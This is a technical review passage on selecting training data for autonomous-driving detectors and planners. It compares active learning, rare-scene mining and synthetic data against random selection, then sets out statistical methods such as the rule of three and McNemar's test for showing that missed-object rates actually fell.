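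*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of rare scenes for end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. Its eleven categories include construction, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and debris or animals on the road. Most categories have written rules, such as "cyclists losing control nearby". A program checks these rules against labels that Waymo's software has already produced, including object positions, tracks, maps and predicted movements. For rare objects that the rules don't cover, Google's multimodal model Gemini searches the database. The same search methods could also find training data for a perception model.

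In one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted roughly 30% of that, which left 0.03% of the original distance. These figures measure how many of the selected scenes were unusual, but not how many unusual scenes the search missed. The search can miss a scene because a rule about objects can't match an object that the automatic labeller overlooked. Reviewing a random sample of the rejected miles would give an estimate of how many were missed, but the sample would have to be large because unusual scenes are so rare.

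In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on a multimodal model, Gemini. They divided logs from Motional, a developer of automated cars, into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds each. They gave Gemini one front-camera image per second and a prompt to describe the scene, summarise how the car drove, list anything unusual and judge whether it affected the car. Gemini then scored each clip from 1 to 10.

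| Score | Meaning | Share of final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving | None |
| 3–4 | Something unusual, but no real effect on the car | None |
| 5–6 | A clear response, such as slowing or yielding | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | Raised risk, such as hard braking or an evasive lane change | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | Imminent collision risk or a highly unusual hazard | 0.4% |

Human experts reviewed the clips with a score of 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them. This rate isn't comparable with Waymo's 30%, because Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs and the two projects defined rare scenes differently. The final dataset has 20,000 clips, so only about 80 fall in the top range. Work zones make up a large share, so a team that trained on the clips as they are would also be choosing to emphasize work zones. Sampling one image per second can also miss a child who is visible for half a second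 between two parked cars.

The prompt gives a low score to any unusual object that didn't change how the car drove. That makes sense for a dataset about driving decisions, since a cow behind a fence doesn't require one. But a car that fails to detect an obstacle may not change its behaviour either. If it passes a mattress on the road without slowing and happens not to hit it, the clip can score 3 or 4 and never reach an expert. To find these failures, the prompt would also have to score whether the car should have reacted.

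## Measured effects of data selection

In experiments, adding examples of one specific situation that a detector handles badly has produced large gains in that situation, but general rules for finding useful images, such as picking the most uncertain ones, have not consistently outperformed random selection. Most of the experiments measured average precision, so they provide only indirect evidence about missed objects.

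### NVIDIA's three rounds of selection

The largest published test is still the 2020 one by Haussmann and colleagues at NVIDIA. They treated most of their 847,000 labelled road images as unlabelled. They trained six detectors on 100,000 random images, then added 200,000 images in each of three rounds, choosing those on which the detectors disagreed most. In one version, they could also select images already in the training set, which then appeared there more than once. The table gives weighted mAP, which averages mAP over several object sizes.

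| Size of training set | Random choice | Selection without repeats | Selection with repeats | Distinct images, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 277,000 |
| 500,000 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 355,000 |
| 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 402,000 |
| All 850,000 | 69.0 | | | |

Selection with repeats did better with 402,000 distinct images than ordinary training did with all 850,000. Haussmann and colleagues write that it needed labels for 42% as many images as random choice, but 402,000 is 57% of the 700,000 that random choice used. The 42% appears to be the share of labels saved.

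Without repeats, the advantage over random choice shrank from 3.2 points to 2.0 and then 0.3. Some of this decline was inevitable, because by the third round both methods had used more than four fifths of the images. But the score also fell, from 70.9 to 69.5, as the training set grew. The later rounds added easier images, which presumably diluted the influence of the hard ones.

In the third round, repeated images account for 3.7 of the 4.0 points by which selection beat random choice. Showing the model a hard image twice gives that image more weight in the average loss, which a team could also do by changing the loss function. Much of the gain credited to data selection here therefore comes from weighting hard images more heavily.

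Compared with training on all the data, the final model's average precision rose most for bicycles (55.6 to 65.3) and people (69.2 to 74.7), but fell for cars from 92.3 to 91.9. That is probably a good trade for safety, although a 0.4-point drop on the most common class could mean many more missed cars, and average precision can't show whether it does. Haussmann and colleagues give one figure per setting, without the variation between training runs.

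The choice of uncertainty measure also mattered. In a separate comparison, selecting images by disagreement between detectors scored 75.3, compared with 73.4 for random selection, but selecting by Monte Carlo dropout scored only 72.0. The images chosen by disagreement also contained 29% more boxes than the random ones, so part of the gain may come from extra labels.

### The night-time test against human experts

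Haussmann and colleagues then tried to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night. An ensemble of eight detectors selected 19,000 of two million night images, and human experts selected another 19,000. The researchers added each set to the 850,000 original images and trained a detector on the result. They held back a tenth of each new set for testing and repeated the split three times.

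The table shows the gain in weighted mAP over a detector trained only on the original images.

| Test images | Who chose the added training images | Bicycle | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Experts | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mixed | Active learning | 5.94 | 3.28 | 1.07 |
| Experts' images only | Experts | 2.28 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Experts' images only | Active learning | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.28 |

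On the mixed test set, the gain for bicycles from active learning is 4.4 times the gain from the experts' data, which is the source of the paper's headline claim of a fourfold advantage. On the experts' images alone, none of which were chosen by active learning, the ratio is 1.4, and the gap between the methods shrinks by about 80%, from 4.58 points to 0.90. The gap for people disappears almost entirely.

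By a rough estimate, active learning improved bicycle average precision by about 8.7 points on the actively selected half of the mixed test set, while the experts' data improved it by 0.4. The estimate assumes that the set is half experts' images and half actively selected ones, and it treats average precision as if it could simply be averaged across the halves. Each detector had trained on images like those in one half of the test set, and the two differed most on the actively selected half.

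The experts' test set has the opposite bias and favours the detector trained on the experts' data. Active learning still matched or beat expert selection on that set for bicycles and people, which is good evidence that it can replace manual selection for this task. The experts also tended to pick many frames from the same video. If frames from one video ended up in both the training and test sets, the measured gain from expert selection on the experts' own images is too high.

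Neither test set is a random sample of night driving, so the experiment doesn't show how much either method would help on an ordinary night. On the original test set, all the new detectors performed about as well as the old one. Haussmann and colleagues conclude that this set doesn't cover all real conditions. A team relying on it would have seen little or no benefit from the new detectors.

The published text and table give different figures for people on the mixed set. The text gives the experts' gain as 1.1% and the advantage of active learning as threefold. The table gives the experts' gain as 0.74, which would make the advantage more than fourfold. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main conclusion, because the advantage for people nearly vanishes on the experts' images either way.

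### Pedestrian misses with active and random selection

Aghdam, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Deep Detection Neural Networks*, measured missed pedestrians directly. They adapted a detector trained on one set of street images to another set over 14 rounds of 500 images each. Their selection rule favours images in which the predictions for neighbouring pixels differ. They compared miss rates at one false alarm per image, averaged over five runs.

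On Caltech Pedestrian, a set of driving videos, the selection rule clearly beat random choice. The comparison was fair because both methods had the same restrictions on picking neighbouring frames. On BDD100K, random choice did better after the first round, and the rule did only slightly better in later rounds. Aghdam and colleagues suspect that their small network couldn't learn much from the harder BDD100K images, regardless of which ones were selected.

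Selecting images by entropy did worse than random selection on Caltech, even though the selected images contained nearly twice as many pedestrians (5,243 against 2,741). The detector had already found many of these pedestrians, but with middling confidence. Larger batches also reduced accuracy. Entropy selection in rounds of 1,500 images produced a less accurate detector from 7,500 images than random selection did from about the same number in rounds of 500.

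The fixed false alarm rate makes this one of the more informative designs, but at ten frames per second, one false alarm per image means ten per second, more than any car could brake for. The researchers also left out pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall, so the results don't cover the distant pedestrians that a fast car has to detect early.

### Results that failed to replicate

*ALBench* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a later benchmark, ran several selection methods with the same detector and budget on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Each method began with 1,000 images and added 1,000 more in each of four rounds. The table shows mAP on the 2007 version.

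| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.8 | 62.1 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| Entropy | 56.4 | 61.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 |
| Aghdam and colleagues' rule | 54.8 | 60.7 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| CALD, a rule based on consistency | 60.0 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 68.5 |

The selection rule by Aghdam and colleagues did worse than random choice in the first two rounds. CALD did best overall but worse than random choice on some classes, including dogs. Feng and colleagues also report that one group found its method, based on how tightly and stably boxes fit, better than random choice, while another group later found it worse.

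The scores in the last column differ by two points, even though the training sets were almost identical. The whole collection has only about 5,000 images, so after four rounds every method had used nearly all of them. The difference may come from chance in training or from the order in which the images arrived, but it can't come from better selection. It is as large as many published gains, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons.

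Results from random selection also vary, because each trial draws a new set. In their experiments with generative verification, Zhang and Gong found deviations between trials of 0.45 to 0.60 on COCO for random selection, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 for the selection criteria. Comparing a method with a single unlucky draw will overstate its benefit.

Many papers don't rerun the competing methods. In their paper on class prototypes, Zhang and Gong ran only their own method and random selection, and quoted every other result from earlier publications. They used the same detector and protocol as those publications so that the figures would be comparable. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but any fault in the earlier figures carries over into the comparison.

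### Recent comparisons with random choice

In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) compared six ways of selecting images for a small detector. They started with labels for 5% of the images and went up to 25%. Their method predicts which kinds of error the detector has made in each image and weights each kind by its effect on average precision. The table gives mAP averaged over this range of labelling, for two runs on each dataset with different random seeds.

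| Selection | BDD100K, run 1 | BDD100K, run 2 | COCO, run 1 | COCO, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Predicted errors (the new method) | 13.9 | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| Coverage, using another network's features | 13.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| BADGE (uncertainty and diversity) | 12.8 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| Entropy | 12.8 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Rarity | 12.9 | 12.1 | 15.2 | 14.9 |

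Selecting images by entropy, rarity or BADGE did worse than random choice in all four runs. Selecting for coverage helped on driving scenes, where recordings are repetitive, but lowered the score by more than a point on COCO. The new method was clearly better than random choice in only two of the four runs. It also needed 1,500 extra labelled images to train its error predictor, which don't count towards the labelling budget. On BDD100K that is nearly half of what one round adds, so a fairer comparison would have given random choice the same number of extra labels.

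Nakaya and colleagues also checked whether images with more errors are more useful. On BDD100K, the images chosen for rarity contained about 8,640 errors per hundred images, compared with 8,320 for the new method, but the detector trained on them scored 0.3 points lower. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding at Waymo that a model can fail on an image and still learn little from it. It is less certain that the new method works by reading the detector's internal features, because a control version that shuffled those features between images did slightly better on BDD100K.

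These results may differ from NVIDIA's because the detectors were at very different stages of training. NVIDIA's first model had already learned from 100,000 images, whereas Nakaya and colleagues started with about 3,500 from BDD100K. A model that still fails on ordinary cars probably gains more from ordinary images than from unusual ones. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a 2026 review of the same methods in ecology, lists early training, large batches and distribution shift as conditions in which active learning can perform the same as or worse than random selection. A team with a well-trained detector and a highly repetitive archive is likely to gain more from active learning than these academic tests suggest.

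Which selection method performs best can also depend on the test images. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, trained detectors with five selection methods on a tenth of KITTI, a driving dataset, and evaluated them on 100 subsets of its validation images. The ranking varied between subsets and changed again on CODA, a set of unusual road scenes. Training one detector on driving data can take 282 GPU hours. Comparing five methods over four rounds with three seeds would require 60 training runs, or almost 17,000 GPU hours, which helps explain why so few papers repeat their runs.

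A simple rule can make random choice harder to beat. In *nnActive* (2025), a benchmark for segmenting 3D medical scans, all the active learning methods were more accurate than plain random choice for the same number of labelled patches. But random choice often beat them when a fixed share of its patches had to contain something other than background. For a driving dataset, a comparable baseline would be a random sample of night images in which the current detector finds at least one person, and the ensemble is worth running only if active learning beats that baseline.

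*Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) adjusts the baseline differently, starting it with 15 random images instead of 50 so that both methods have a similar number of labelled objects. In *HeAL3D*, Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp (2025) matched the mAP of full training on KITTI with 24% of the samples, but equal mAP doesn't establish that the smaller training set preserves performance on rare objects, which contribute little to the score.

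### Synthetic clips of a rare truck

The results are much more striking when a team knows exactly what its detector misses. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a truck loaded with large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving had produced fewer than five clips of such trucks. The researchers adapted a video generator to these examples and used it to make 500 synthetic ten-second clips.

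| Training data | Recall on tree-hauling trucks | mAP on the regular test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, with 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The detector went from finding one of the 99 labelled boxes in the test to finding 69. This count measures misses directly, and the change is too large to be chance variation in training. The regular mAP hardly changed, so it would not have shown the improvement.

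This result is still a single case. At ten frames per second, one truck in view for ten seconds could supply all 99 boxes, and Cheng and colleagues don't state how many different trucks they show. Because so few real clips exist, some of the tested trucks may also have appeared in the clips used to adapt the generator, in which case the detector may have learned to recognise those particular trucks. The researchers don't report how often the new detector reports a tree-hauling truck where there is only a roadside tree, the false alarm this training would be most likely to cause.

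Gains have been smaller for rare but more ordinary objects. The truck's score started from almost zero, so it had much more room to improve. *SynthDrive* (2025) added about 60,000 synthetic warning signs and tripods to a driving dataset, which raised average precision on these categories by 3.5% and average recall by 4.0%. In a second experiment, on nuScenes, synthetic data improved the score for motorcycles by 4.0% and overall mAP by 2.1%.

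*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that gains on synthetic scenes may not reduce risk on real roads, and that unfiltered synthetic data can harm calibration. Cheng and colleagues avoid the first problem if their 99 boxes come from real recordings, as the truck's rarity in their logs suggests. The calibration risk is a reason to repeat any test of a confidence loss after adding synthetic data, since the old confidence threshold may no longer be right.

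### Simulated hard cases for planning

*RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) added 47,553 simulated samples to 28,130 real ones from nuScenes. The simulated set had far more night, rain and turning than the real one, and included dangerous events such as pedestrians stepping into the road. The model plans a path directly from camera images, so the experiment measures planning rather than perception. The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's.

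| Model and training data | Night | Turns | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, real data only | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| VAD, with simulated hard cases | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| RoboTron-Sim, real data only | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| RoboTron-Sim, with typical simulated scenes | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| RoboTron-Sim, with simulated hard cases | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Training on the hard cases cut RoboTron-Sim's error by 42% to 52% but hardly changed that of VAD, an established planner. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to their model's prompt, which indicates whether a scene is simulated, and its encoder, which accounts for each camera's position. RoboTron-Sim also started with much higher error than VAD in all three conditions, which explains part of the difference. Its final errors are 13% to 32% lower than VAD's, a smaller improvement than the 42% to 52% reduction suggests.

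The comparison with typical simulated scenes isolates the effect of selection. Training on hard cases gave much better results for turns and rain, while training on typical scenes gave slightly better results for straight roads and sunshine. At night, the rate of collisions along the planned path fell from 2.71% to 1.56%. These collisions are hypothetical because the test compares plans with recorded traffic without driving them.

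### Forgetting after training on rare scenes

Continuing to train an existing model only on new night scenes takes much less compute than starting again, but the model can lose what it learned before. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a detector was trained on simulated day scenes and then fine-tuned on night scenes, and its mAP on day scenes fell by 7.47 points to 28.76.

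Forgetting may not affect every part of a detector equally. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify them. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) traces most of the forgetting to the classifier, while the proposals hardly get worse. A detector that has forgotten an object may therefore still propose a region around it, then discard the region because of its low score. The second, lower threshold from the sofa example might recover some of these objects.

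Fine-tuning on driving data can also make a model forget objects it learned from other data. Mao and colleagues studied six vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text before they are trained for driving. They asked the models to describe 1,000 rare road scenes, and another language model judged which of the important objects each description mentioned. After fine-tuning on driving data, recall, the share of important objects mentioned, fell for all six models. One model's recall fell from 43.3% to 25.1% while its score on questions about traffic rose from 35.9 to 47.0, so the usual driving benchmark would not have revealed the loss.

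This measures misses only indirectly. The prompts did not specify what to mention, and a model trained on short answers about traffic may detect a rock but leave it out of its answer. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a change in style. Style can't explain everything, though, because Mao and colleagues show one fine-tuned model planning an unsafe path near kerbs and rocks that its original version had recognised.

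Mixing old and new data is the simplest protection. Haussmann and colleagues trained on all 850,000 original images together with the new night scenes, and performance on the original test set didn't drop. Cheng and colleagues did the same with their trucks. Another option is to leave the original weights unchanged and train additional parts, as PoDS does for segmentation. Mao and colleagues used a method of this kind, and their model kept 79% of its original recall, compared with about 64% after ordinary fine-tuning.

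### Better averages and worse groups

Even when a team trains from scratch, selection changes the mix of situations the model learns from. If $S=1$ means an image was selected, the model trains on $P(x \mid S=1)$ but has to work on $P(x)$. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) points out that this is the same kind of shift as selection bias, which researchers normally try to remove from their data.

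In a hypothetical example, a detector is tested on 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of whom use wheelchairs. After a new round of data selection, its miss rate falls from 10% to 8% for people on foot but rises from 30% to 40% for wheelchair users. Total misses fall from 1,100 to 960, which the team reports as a 13% improvement, even though the number of wheelchair users missed rises from 150 to 200.

Data pruning, which removes images from a labelled set to reduce the computation needed for training, can severely harm accuracy on some groups of images. *RCAP* (2026) reports accuracy on the worst-performing group in six image classification datasets. Two established pruning methods failed entirely for the worst group on ImageNet, and a third produced models that performed no better than random guessing on four of the six datasets. The paper's own method selects images partly by class. On three datasets,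 it gave the worst group better accuracy than training on all the data, even after removing 90% of the images, because the remaining images were more evenly balanced between classes.

Selection can help a neglected group if the rule accounts for it, but many important groups have no label of their own. A wheelchair user is usually labeled just "pedestrian", so a rule that balances classes won't correct for how few there are. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) describes the effect of selection on data with such hidden biases as underexplored, and adds that measures to protect small groups can lower ordinary accuracy.

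Smaller shifts in performance between groups are common in driving data. In NVIDIA's experiment, performance fell slightly on cars and rose on every other class. One of the rules for selecting lidar scenes in *TSceneJAL* (2024) did worse on cars than random selection. Cars are common, so neither loss is likely to be the most dangerous kind, but both show that a higher average can hide a decline in one class.

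### Studies that counted missed objects

| Study | What it measured | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haussmann and colleagues | Weighted mAP | Not separately | Not separately |
| Aghdam and colleagues | Pedestrian miss rate | Yes | Fixed at one per image |
| Feng and colleagues | mAP | Not separately | Not separately |
| Nakaya and colleagues | mAP | Not separately | Not separately |
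| Rivera and colleagues | mAP | Not separately | Not separately |
| Cheng and colleagues | Recall for one kind of truck, and mAP | Yes | Not for the truck |
| *SynthDrive* | Average precision and average recall | Partly | Not separately |
| Mao and colleagues | Objects mentioned in a description | Indirectly | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Planned path and collisions | No | No |

Only Aghdam and colleagues' 2019 study reports misses at a stated false alarm rate. None of the studies measured silent failures at a threshold that a car would use. Because mAP can rise without misses falling, teams that have already run a data selection experiment should compute the miss rate from their stored predictions, which usually requires no further training.

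### Data selection within adversarial training

Selection can also happen within each training step. In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues combined it with adversarial training to reduce the drop in accuracy on unaltered images. Each batch contains unaltered images and adversarially altered copies. The network processes all of them, but only the half with the highest loss contributes to the weight update.

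Mendonça and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8 steps. Training on only the worst half of each batch gave slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images than training on the whole batch, and about the same accuracy under attack. It also did better than training on a random half. Keeping less than half brought no further gain. Most of the selected images were altered ones early in training, but the balance later moved towards unaltered images. The researchers suggest that the network first learns to resist the attack and then recovers its ordinary accuracy.

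Total training time fell by only about 2%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds, because the method still has to search for an altered version of every image before it can decide which to keep. Testing used the same standard gradient attack as training, so a stronger or different attack might give a less favourable result.

High-loss selection would keep selecting mislabelled images, because an image with a wrong label has a high loss for as long as the model is right about it. CIFAR-10 would hardly reveal this problem because its labels are clean, but road datasets contain such mistakes, as the mislabelled boxes in Waymo's rarity ranking showed. The experiment also includes no unfamiliar images, so it doesn't show how data selection would interact with ACET or outlier exposure. A team that wants to use both remedies would have to train four versions of its model (with neither, with each alone,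 and with both) and compare their misses and false alarms on the same recordings.

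## Testing whether the failure rate fell

The published experiments rarely counted silent failures, so a team has to run its own test to find out whether either remedy made its model safer. When testing on recorded driving, the team can easily count the same event many times or include data it used to develop the model.

### A test plan

A reviewer can check a claimed improvement against these steps:

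1. Define an encounter and a failure. An encounter might be one pedestrian who enters the car's path, and a failure might be no detection and no low-confidence warning by the time the car has to brake.
2. Write down the operating conditions, the rule for setting the confidence threshold, the subgroups to report and the largest acceptable rise in false alarms.
3. Calculate how many encounters the test needs, and file the plan with a date.
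4. Set aside recordings that played no part in training, data selection or threshold setting.
5. Run the old and new models on the same encounters and record each outcome by type.
6. Compare the models encounter by encounter, overall and within each subgroup.
7. Repeat the comparison with models trained from other random seeds.
8. Report every planned comparison, including those that showed no improvement.

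When Patel and Jung (2026) tested lidar detectors in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, they stored their error limits and predictions in version control, with a date, before computing any result. They later added another analysis and labelled it as an addition, so readers can give it less weight.

The plan should set the threshold by a rule rather than at a fixed number such as 0.5. A confidence loss changes the scale of the scores, so the same number can be strict for one model and lenient for the other. A suitable rule would be to choose, for each model, the threshold that rejects 2% of its correct outputs on a separate tuning set. Both models then cause about the same number of needless fallbacks, which makes their silent failure rates comparable.

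The outcome type in step 5 matters because a missed pedestrian and a phantom one have different consequences. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when logs record only that some failure happened, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use them cautiously. They also point out that if the car intervened, for example by braking, and nothing happened, the recording doesn't show whether the intervention was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction.

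Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, recommend listing "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold, such as insufficient test coverage. The list is most useful before the test, when the team can still record more data.

### Separate test data

A test set can be biased even if it shares no images with the training set. Willers and colleagues warn that developers who keep adjusting a model until it meets its goals on a test set are optimising for that set, even if the model never trains on it. The rule used to select training data can also bias the results if it chose the test images too. In NVIDIA's night-time experiment, most of the advantage disappeared on images that the rule hadn't chosen. The safest approach is to set aside recordings of whole drives before selection begins and test on them only once.

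A team needs a random sample of driving to estimate how often failures happen, and a separate set of difficult cases to find weaknesses much faster. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes how to build the second set. The method adds images that fill gaps in the specified conditions or contain disturbances, and keeps an addition if it lowers the measured performance. Because the images are chosen to lower the score, a miss rate of 20% on this set doesn't directly measure the miss rate on the road.

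### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in $n$ independent encounters, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A test of 10,000 encounters without a failure would only show that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

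Each failure raises the requirement:

| Failures in the test | Upper limit on the rate | Encounters needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 30,000 |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 47,000 |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 63,000 |
| 3 | $7.8/n$ | 78,000 |

The team has to choose the number of encounters in advance. If it plans for 30,000, sees a failure and extends the test until the calculation gives 95% confidence, the real confidence is lower.

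The test distance needed for a whole vehicle quickly becomes impractical. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that showing fewer than 7.1 failures per billion miles, with a safety factor of two, requires about 844 million miles without a failure.

The result also applies only to the model tested. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that these calculations assume a constant failure rate, which may not hold after a software update or a change of environment. Retraining with a new loss or new data is such an update. Some Bayesian methods can reuse part of the old evidence, but they need an assumption about how the new model relates to the old one, which is what a team is trying to establish.

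### Why video frames are not independent

A camera that records ten frames per second during a five-second encounter produces 50 images of one pedestrian. Misses of unusual objects tend to persist from frame to frame, so these images are not independent trials, and the rule of three should use the number of encounters. For a test with 600 such encounters, it gives a limit of 0.5%. Using the 30,000 frames instead would give 0.01%, which is too low.

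Salako and Muhammad therefore count one decision per situation that requires a decision, rather than one per camera sample. They still regard independence as only an approximation, because successive decisions can be linked.

Patel and Jung measured how much the choice of unit matters. They chose an uncertainty threshold that kept a lidar detector's wrong detections below a limit in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it still did so in another, such as rain. Each test could show that the detector met the limit, show that it exceeded the limit, or be inconclusive.

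| Unit counted as one trial | Tests that reached a conclusion |
|---|---|
| Frame | 168 of 240 |
| Recorded sequence | 5 of 240 |

All five conclusions in the second row were for the loosest limit, 10%. To show that wrong detections stay below 1%, a team needs at least 299 independent recordings of each condition to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of which show rain in daylight. Many published comparisons on this dataset use thousands of frames but have far too few independent events to support a safety claim.

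Separate recordings can also be related. Patel and Jung point out that several nuScenes scenes may come from one drive, with the same vehicle, day and weather. If failures cluster by drive, a cautious team would treat the whole drive as the unit of analysis.

### Conditions and subgroups

The rule of three applies to each subgroup separately. If a test of 30,000 pedestrians includes 500 wheelchair users and the model detects all of them, the upper limit on its miss rate for wheelchair users is 0.6%, or 1 in 167. The team can't use the other 29,500 encounters to lower this limit unless it can justify assuming that the model detects both groups equally well.

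Testing many subgroups also makes a lucky result more likely. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error probability by the number of claims in the safety argument. With 20 subgroups and no failures, the limit for each becomes about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$, so each subgroup needs twice as many encounters.

A team can record rare conditions more often than they occur, which is usually the only way to get enough encounters. It then has to weight each condition by its true frequency when it calculates the overall rate. If half the test encounters happened at night, and the miss rate was 3% at night and 1% by day, the plain average is 2%. But if only a tenth of real encounters happen at night, the rate to report is $0.1 \times 3\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 1.2\%$.

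The lidar experiment shows why each condition needs its own test. With a threshold chosen in clear weather, an average of 9% of the accepted detections per frame were wrong in clear weather, compared with 17% in rain. AUROC was slightly higher in rain (0.856, compared with 0.844 in clear weather), so a team that looked only at AUROC would have expected the threshold to work at least as well there. The 17% is a rough estimate because there were so few rain recordings, and the rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic.

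When Patel and Jung counted frames, some thresholds did stay within a 1% limit in a new condition. But those thresholds accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so they kept out wrong detections largely by rejecting most real cars. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

### Comparing both models on the same encounters

Showing that one model fails less often than another usually takes fewer encounters than proving a very low rate, especially if both models see the same ones. Encounters that both models handle correctly, or that both miss, don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test uses only the encounters on which they differ:

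$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of old misses that the new model fixes, and $c$ is the number of new misses it introduces. If the models were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a new miss. The table shows the test results for two possible new models, each run on 10,000 encounters.

| | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's misses | 120 | 120 |
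| New model's misses | 100 | 100 |
| Both models miss | 70 | 10 |
| Only the old model misses ($b$) | 50 | 110 |
| Only the new model misses ($c$) | 30 | 90 |
| $\chi^2$ | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| p-value | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Net reduction, 95% interval | 2 to 38 misses | −8 to 48 misses |

Both models reduce misses by 17%, but there is reasonable evidence of an improvement only for model A. If each model were only as good as the one it was compared with, a difference this large would occur in about one test in 40 for A and one in six for B. Even for A, the true reduction could be as small as 2 misses per 10,000 encounters. If the team had ignored the pairing and treated the 120 and 100 misses as results from separate tests, the p-value for A would have been about 0.18.

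Model B also misses 90 pedestrians whom the old model detected, and the total doesn't show these new dangers. The tracker settings, the planner and the driver's habits may all be adapted to the old model's weaknesses, so new weaknesses can cause harm even if there are slightly fewer of them. A reviewer should ask to see all 90 encounters and check whether they share a feature, such as dark clothing or a particular crossing.

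*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all test inputs, which is 0.3% for A and 0.9% for B. Data selection can increase this rate while improving average accuracy. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) retrained classifiers after each round of active learning. Accuracy rose on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but negative flips became rarer on CIFAR-10 and more common on CIFAR-100. They also became more common when the researchers made some classes scarce in training but common in the test set. Driving data have a similar imbalance when a safety test deliberately includes many rare objects.

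The team should also plan the size of the paired test. If the true rates match the table, a test of model A on 10,000 encounters has only about a 60% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. An 80% chance would require about 16,000 encounters for model A and 39,000 for model B. For a detector that misses only one pedestrian in 10,000, random driving would supply too few misses for any comparison. The team could instead compare the models on a fixed set of difficult encounters, but the result would apply only to difficult encounters.

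False alarms also need a paired comparison. The upper end of the confidence interval has to stay below the limit set in step 2. Finding no significant change isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a real increase.

### Repeating the training

McNemar's test compares two trained models, but it can't show that the training method caused the difference, because training twice with the same method and different random seeds also produces models with different misses. Before attributing 90 new misses to a confidence loss, a team should retrain with the old method and a new seed, then count the new misses. If there are 85, the loss accounts for few of the 90. The 90 missed pedestrians still matter when deciding whether to install that particular model.

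Small gains are often within this variation. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) compares YOLO detectors trained with and without added generated images. For pedestrian detectors that started from pretrained weights, the confidence interval for the gain across three seeds included zero. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) reports scores for small detectors trained ten times on each of 100 datasets. The scores varied much more on a single dataset than when averaged over many, and a vehicle developer usually has only one.

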